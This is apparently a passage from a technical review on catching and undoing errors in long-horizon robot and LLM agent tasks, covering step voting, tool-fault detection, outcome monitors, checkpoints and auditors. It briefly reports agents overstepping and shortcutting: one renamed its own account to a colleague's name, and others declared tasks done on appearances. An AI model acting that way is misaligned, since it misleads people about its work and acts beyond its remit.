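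Zhang and colleagues' result on Tool Hang is the hardest to reconcile with the memory account, because executing more actions before looking again helped even though the expert had no randomness or hidden memory.

Zeng and colleagues offer two possible explanations. One is that the learners had only 50 or 100 demonstrations, which left more room for compounding errors. This fits their finding that a policy trained on 100 demonstrations from a Markovian expert did best when it executed four actions before looking again.

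The other explanation is that the expert succeeded only about 70% of the time and the training data excluded its failures, which could make the remaining demonstrations non-Markovian. Filtering can have this effect when an expert sometimes acts at random, but it is hard to see how it could here. Deleting failed runs removes some states from the data, but a deterministic expert still takes the same action in each remaining state. Repeating the experiment with 1,000 demonstrations would better test whether scarce data caused the result.

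The theories also differ about what makes chunks safe. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee doesn't get worse with the horizon, but it requires a system that shrinks deviations, a property Goyal rarely observed. Lazzati and colleagues assume only that the system doesn't enlarge deviations, so their limit still grows with the horizon.

In Goyal's tests, replanning at every step rarely reduced an error either, so executing a chunk of actions without replanning lost little reliable correction. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that replanning becomes more valuable when the policy has enough information to react well.

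### Choosing how many actions to execute

Engineers often fix the execution length without testing alternatives, but Zeng and colleagues found that the best choice can raise the success rate by tens of percentage points. With 50 to 100 human demonstrations and a policy that takes one or two frames as input, chunks of moderate length are the safer starting point. With several hundred demonstrations, four to eight frames and a shorter execution length are worth trying.

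Longer memory makes it more important to choose the right saved version of the network. On the pill task, using the latest version instead of an earlier one lowered success by up to 40%. Training five networks is another option but takes about five times as much computation.

Removing pauses from the demonstrations may also help. Lazzati and colleagues tested π₀.₅, a large robot policy that other researchers had adapted to Libero, on four smaller sets of Libero tasks. When executing one action at a time, π₀.₅ succeeded in 84% to 97% of runs, compared with 20% to 63% for their own networks. They suspect that removing pauses from its training data contributed, though π₀.₅ also had far more training.

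*What Makes a VLA Reactive?* (2026) notes that executing fewer actions before looking again requires more computation and creates more transitions between separately generated chunks. Zeng and colleagues smoothed these transitions on their real robot by blending the end of each chunk into the next. Lazzati and colleagues started computing each action one step early, so even their "single-step" policy acted on a slightly old observation.

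The execution length can also change during a task. *Dynamic Execution Horizon Prediction for Chunk-based Robot Policies* (2026) questions the usual fixed length and lists several methods that vary it, including one that compares successive chunks. The method in *Don't Throw Away the Tail* (2026) keeps executing a chunk until the predicted velocity starts to fluctuate.

Goyal's measurements suggest another possible signal. Using camera images and the robot's own position, a network could often distinguish states where an error would grow during a chunk from states where it would shrink. Given one state of each kind, it ranked them correctly 63% to 94% of the time, depending on the task. It was less consistent at predicting what would happen if the policy replanned. A controller could therefore use such a network to spot when a long chunk is risky, but not to tell reliably whether looking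 again would help.

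## Catching and undoing errors while the plan runs

A system can also catch an error after making it and undo the damage before going on. Suppose it errs at a share e of its steps, any error left in place ruins the task, and it catches and undoes a share c of its errors. Its effective error rate is then e(1 − c), and it completes n steps with probability (1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ. With e = 2% and 100 steps:

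| Errors caught and undone | Effective error rate | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 13% |
| 50% | 1% | 37% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 82% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 98% |

Catching and undoing nine errors in ten makes the horizon about ten times as long at any given success rate.

The share of errors a system catches and undoes, c, is hard to raise because it is the product of three rates. If 90% of errors are reversible, the system notices 60% of those, and 80% of its repairs work, c is only 43%. With a 2% error rate per step, success over 100 steps is then 32%. If one error in ten is irreversible, success can't exceed 82% however good the checks are. The system therefore has to check irreversible actions, such as payments or deletions, before taking them.

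False alarms also cause problems. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors but also flags 5% of correct steps. In 100 steps it will raise about two true alarms and five false ones. Each false alarm takes time to recheck. If the system also responds to one false alarm in five by replacing a correct result with a wrong one, the effective error rate rises from 0.2% to about 1.2%, and success falls from 82% to 31%. Gemini 1.5 Flash had this problem before it was trained to correct itself, and its score fell when it reconsidered its answers.

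### Voting on each step

One way to catch errors is to attempt the same step several times and compare the answers. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, sample a language model's answers to a step until one answer has k more votes than any other. Suppose each vote is right with probability p, independently of the rest, and every wrong vote goes to the same rival answer. The chance of choosing the right answer is then

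1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

To see why, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and switch every right vote to wrong and every wrong vote to right. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original has k more right votes than wrong ones, so the new sequence is ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ times as likely. This ratio is the same for every such pair of sequences, so it also gives the odds of a wrong choice against a right one.

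At p = 0.9, each extra vote in the required lead makes a wrong choice nine times rarer:

| Required lead (k) | Average votes per step | Expected wrong choices in a million steps | Success over a million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.25 | 17 | almost 0% |
| 6 | 7.5 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 7 | 8.75 | 0.2 | 81% |
| 8 | 10 | 0.02 | 98% |

The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times longer would need a lead only three or four votes larger.

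### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third peg. The player moves one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves.

Each move was a separate task for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. The prompt gave the current position, the previous move and a fixed procedure. On every other turn, the model had to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise, and on the others it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk in place. It replied with a move and the resulting position, and the winning reply went into the next prompt. No prompt contained a long history, so there was little room for self-conditioning.

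The program threw away any answer longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. The model's error rate was about 0.1% for short answers but about 10% for answers longer than roughly 700 tokens. In one long answer that Meyerson and colleagues published, the model made an early mistake and then reasoned in circles. The format check also rejected any position in which a disk was missing or appeared twice, so it caught some wrong answers directly.

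With a required lead of three votes, the system completed the puzzle without an error. This took at least three calls per step, or more than three million calls in all. Meyerson and colleagues estimated that the other commercial models they considered would have cost thousands of dollars more.

Few real tasks divide as neatly as this one, in which every step had one short correct answer that the program could compare exactly with other answers. The prompt also supplied the plan, so the experiment tested only execution. A short conventional program could have produced the same moves. In a preliminary experiment on multiplication, the system had to divide up the work itself. With enough votes, it solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers.

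The assumption that errors are independent is the hardest to guarantee. Voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one. If the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time at some step, voting until one answer leads by three picks the right answer only 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of seven lowers that to 6%. One such step would probably make the whole run fail.

A few steps in the experiment were much harder for the model, for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 votes. In two wrong answers from that step, the model misread which disk was on top of a peg and chose the same illegal move. It wrote the resulting position differently each time, so the program counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes. Discarding suspect answers, meaning long or badly formatted ones, also helped. If errors had been independent, at most one or two steps should have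 had two wrong answers in their first two votes. Many more did when the program accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting.

Voting on whole answers, such as complete computer programs, is more common, but it becomes impractical on long tasks. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps and the model gets each right 99% of the time. About one complete attempt in 23,000 will be flawless, so a vote among 100 attempts will almost never include a right answer. Voting on each step until one answer leads by three votes would complete the whole task correctly 99.9% of the time and take about 3,100 one-step calls. In general, if each sample covers m steps and p is the chance of getting one step right, the computation needed grows in proportion to p⁻ᵐ. Voting on whole answers also can't remove a mistake that most of the attempts share.

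### Which errors agents notice

An agent that books flights or edits files can't safely repeat every action and take a vote, so it has to notice errors in the results it gets back. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested this with six language models on 24 tasks, including booking travel and managing files, by planting one fault per run in the models' tools. Three kinds of fault produced an error message. The fourth returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number off by 20% to 60%.

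| What the tool returned | Runs in which the agent treated the result as a problem |
|---|---|
| Error message: the tool timed out | 91.6% |
| Error message: the tool no longer exists | 91.2% |
| Error message: a parameter has a new name | 91.2% |
| Wrong value, no error message | 58.8% |
| Correct value | 26.8% |

Agents reported a problem in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked, so some of the 58.8% were probably false alarms that happened to be right. If agents raised false alarms at the same rate when the tool failed, they reacted to the wrong value itself in only about 44% of the runs without a false alarm.

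Telling the agent to check every tool result didn't help. The two models given this instruction detected 59.6% of wrong values, compared with 60.6% without it. Models that reason before answering noticed fewer faults than ordinary models from the same family. They changed their plans more often but recovered no more often. The models came from the Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, so the newest agents may do better.

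Newer agents show a similar pattern. In *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 14 agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, played a survival game for seven hours. When the game reported a problem, most agents eventually solved it. Every agent that ran out of food found more, and every agent that tried to build on an invalid site eventually found a valid one, though one received 468 rejections first.

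The agents did worse when no message told them something was missing. Five of them built all 37 pieces of a house, but only three fitted the door with a lock, which took two units of wood and one of stone. The instructions described the lock on the same page as the house. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 moved on as soon as the progress counter reached 37. This is weak evidence of forgetting, since the agents chose their own goals and played only once. They may have decided a lock wasn't worth the trouble.

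Agents often fail to correct their mistakes, even after an error message. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026), hardware faults caused models to write malformed tool calls, and agents recovered from only 3.3% to 25.9% of these calls. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, a small model, later corrected 19% of its faulty steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs that contained any.

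The evidence an agent needs to catch an error is often already in its history. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In 72% of them, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by retrying or making a new plan, but they never fully removed the false belief or wrong data behind it. The sample leaves out runs that succeeded, including any in which a repair worked, so it can't show how often agents repair their errors.

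### Automatic checks on results

A program can check results without relying on the agent to notice a fault. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) extracted 15,041 rules from 400 normal workflows. One type of rule requires a number that was always positive, such as a price, to stay positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program passes the result on with a note that names the rule and lists tools the agent could use to recover.

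The rules caught 79.6% of wrong results and raised false alarms on 1.39% of correct ones. At that rate, an agent that makes 50 tool calls has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm.

On 80 difficult workflows with planted faults, the notes raised completion from 10.9% to 28.1% across four models. The gain seems to have come from the list of recovery tools, because notes without the list did no better than no notes. More detail about the fault made no detectable difference. Kraishan's instruction to check results included no such list, which may be one reason it didn't improve recovery.

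The rules work best on the kinds of fault they describe. When faults were modelled on real incidents, detection fell to 46% for kinds the rules didn't describe, and the notes did not improve completion. Rules about tool results also can't detect that the agent never took a step, such as fitting the lock.

Getting the correct value may not be enough to undo an error. In a case from *RITE* (2026), a study of shopping agents, an agent fetched the correct value again after a silent error but overwrote it later in its reasoning. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of scientific tools, recommends keeping warnings about a tool's limits attached to its results through to the final output.

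### Returning to a saved state

If an agent can't repair the damage from where it is, it can start again or return to a saved state, called a checkpoint. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p and the agent notices every error at once. The average number of steps it needs to get n right in a row is

(p⁻ⁿ − 1)/(1 − p).

An agent that is 98% accurate per step and restarts after every error needs 327 steps on average to finish a 100-step task. With a checkpoint after every ten steps, it needs 112. A 1,000-step task takes about 30 billion steps on average without checkpoints and 1,119 with them.

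*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's context and files at every decision. When the agent gets stuck, it chooses an earlier point and writes a note about what it has learned. The software then restores the context and files from that point and adds the note. Zhuang and colleagues tested this on 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each submission, the agent received a description of the first requirement it had failed. A run ended if the agent failed the same requirement five times in a row.

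| Method, with GPT-5.4 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Continue from the current state | 62.2% |
| Restore files and context, and add a note | 87.8% |
| Restore context and add a note, but leave the files | 43.9% |
| Restore files and add a note, but leave the context | 65.9% |
| Restore files and context, without a note | 51.2% |

Restoring the context without the files did worse than not going back at all, probably because the agent's history no longer matched its files. Leaving the failed attempt in the context also lowered success by 22 points. But the agent still needed a note about that attempt, or it could repeat the mistake. This may help explain why experiments that simply delete old context have had mixed results.

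In one task, the smaller GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library and list a set of image files without changing six deliberately damaged ones. It ran a program with the wrong setting, which overwrote all six. When it continued after the mistake, it couldn't recreate the originals. Restarting the task restored the files but discarded the finished library repairs, and none of 26 restarts met every requirement. Returning to the point just before the mistake restored the files and kept the repairs, and the model then completed the task.

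Zhuang and colleagues chose tasks in which ordinary tools often can't undo a mistake, which favours their method. The gain was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of command-line tasks. The success rate was 78.7% when the agent continued, 70.8% when it started again and 83.1% when it used checkpoints. The agent also learned from the feedback after each submission that something was wrong, so these results don't show how well it would do if it had to notice errors by itself.

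The software restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't take back a payment or an email. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that needed information from a colleague named Alex Turner. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited 81 turns for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back.

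According to the annotating model, returning the agents to the moment before the error would have been enough to fix 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the agents would probably have repeated the error.

### Independent audits of progress

An agent that judges its own work may record a task as finished when it isn't, then build on that mistake. *LongHorizon-Harness* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into three roles. A manager sets one subtask at a time, and an executor carries it out without seeing the full history of earlier subtasks. An auditor then inspects the files or the screen but may not change them. The manager marks a requirement as complete only if the auditor has confirmed it.

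One task required changing heading styles through a word processor's menus. An agent working alone edited the underlying file directly, stopped when the headings looked right and scored zero. The audited system used the menus, the auditor confirmed the style of all 15 headings, and the system scored 0.89 out of 1. In another task, an agent working alone kept returning to an unresponsive dialog box for more than 400 steps. The audited system recorded the problem and moved on to the evidence it still needed.

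| Tasks | Model | Success without audits | Success with audits | Change in tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeaveBench (screen and command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 51.8% | 80.7% | 2.3 times as many |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 69.7% | 77.2% | 24% fewer |
| OSWorld 2.0 (desktop work) | Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 8.3% | 3.6 times as many output tokens |
| 34 tasks from OSWorld 2.0 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.6% | 35.3% | Not reported |

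Audits account for only part of these gains, because the system also divided the work into subtasks and gave each executor a fresh context. On OSWorld, the system could also use the command line, while the agents it was compared with acted through the screen one action at a time. The auditor used the same model as the executor, so both may miss the same errors even though they work from separate contexts.

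On 17 game tasks from WeaveBench, the system with Qwen 3.7-Plus used about three times as many tokens as the agent alone, but with Claude Opus 4.7 it used a third fewer. Ma and colleagues suggest that a stronger model needs fewer rounds of correction.

Wang and colleagues' annotations also suggest that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught the error in 74% of the failed runs, though nobody reran the agents with such a judge to test this. In Ma and colleagues' tests, gains were smaller on several kinds of short analytical task, and success sometimes fell. In such tasks, an auditor may reject a wrong answer, but the model may still be unable to find the right one.
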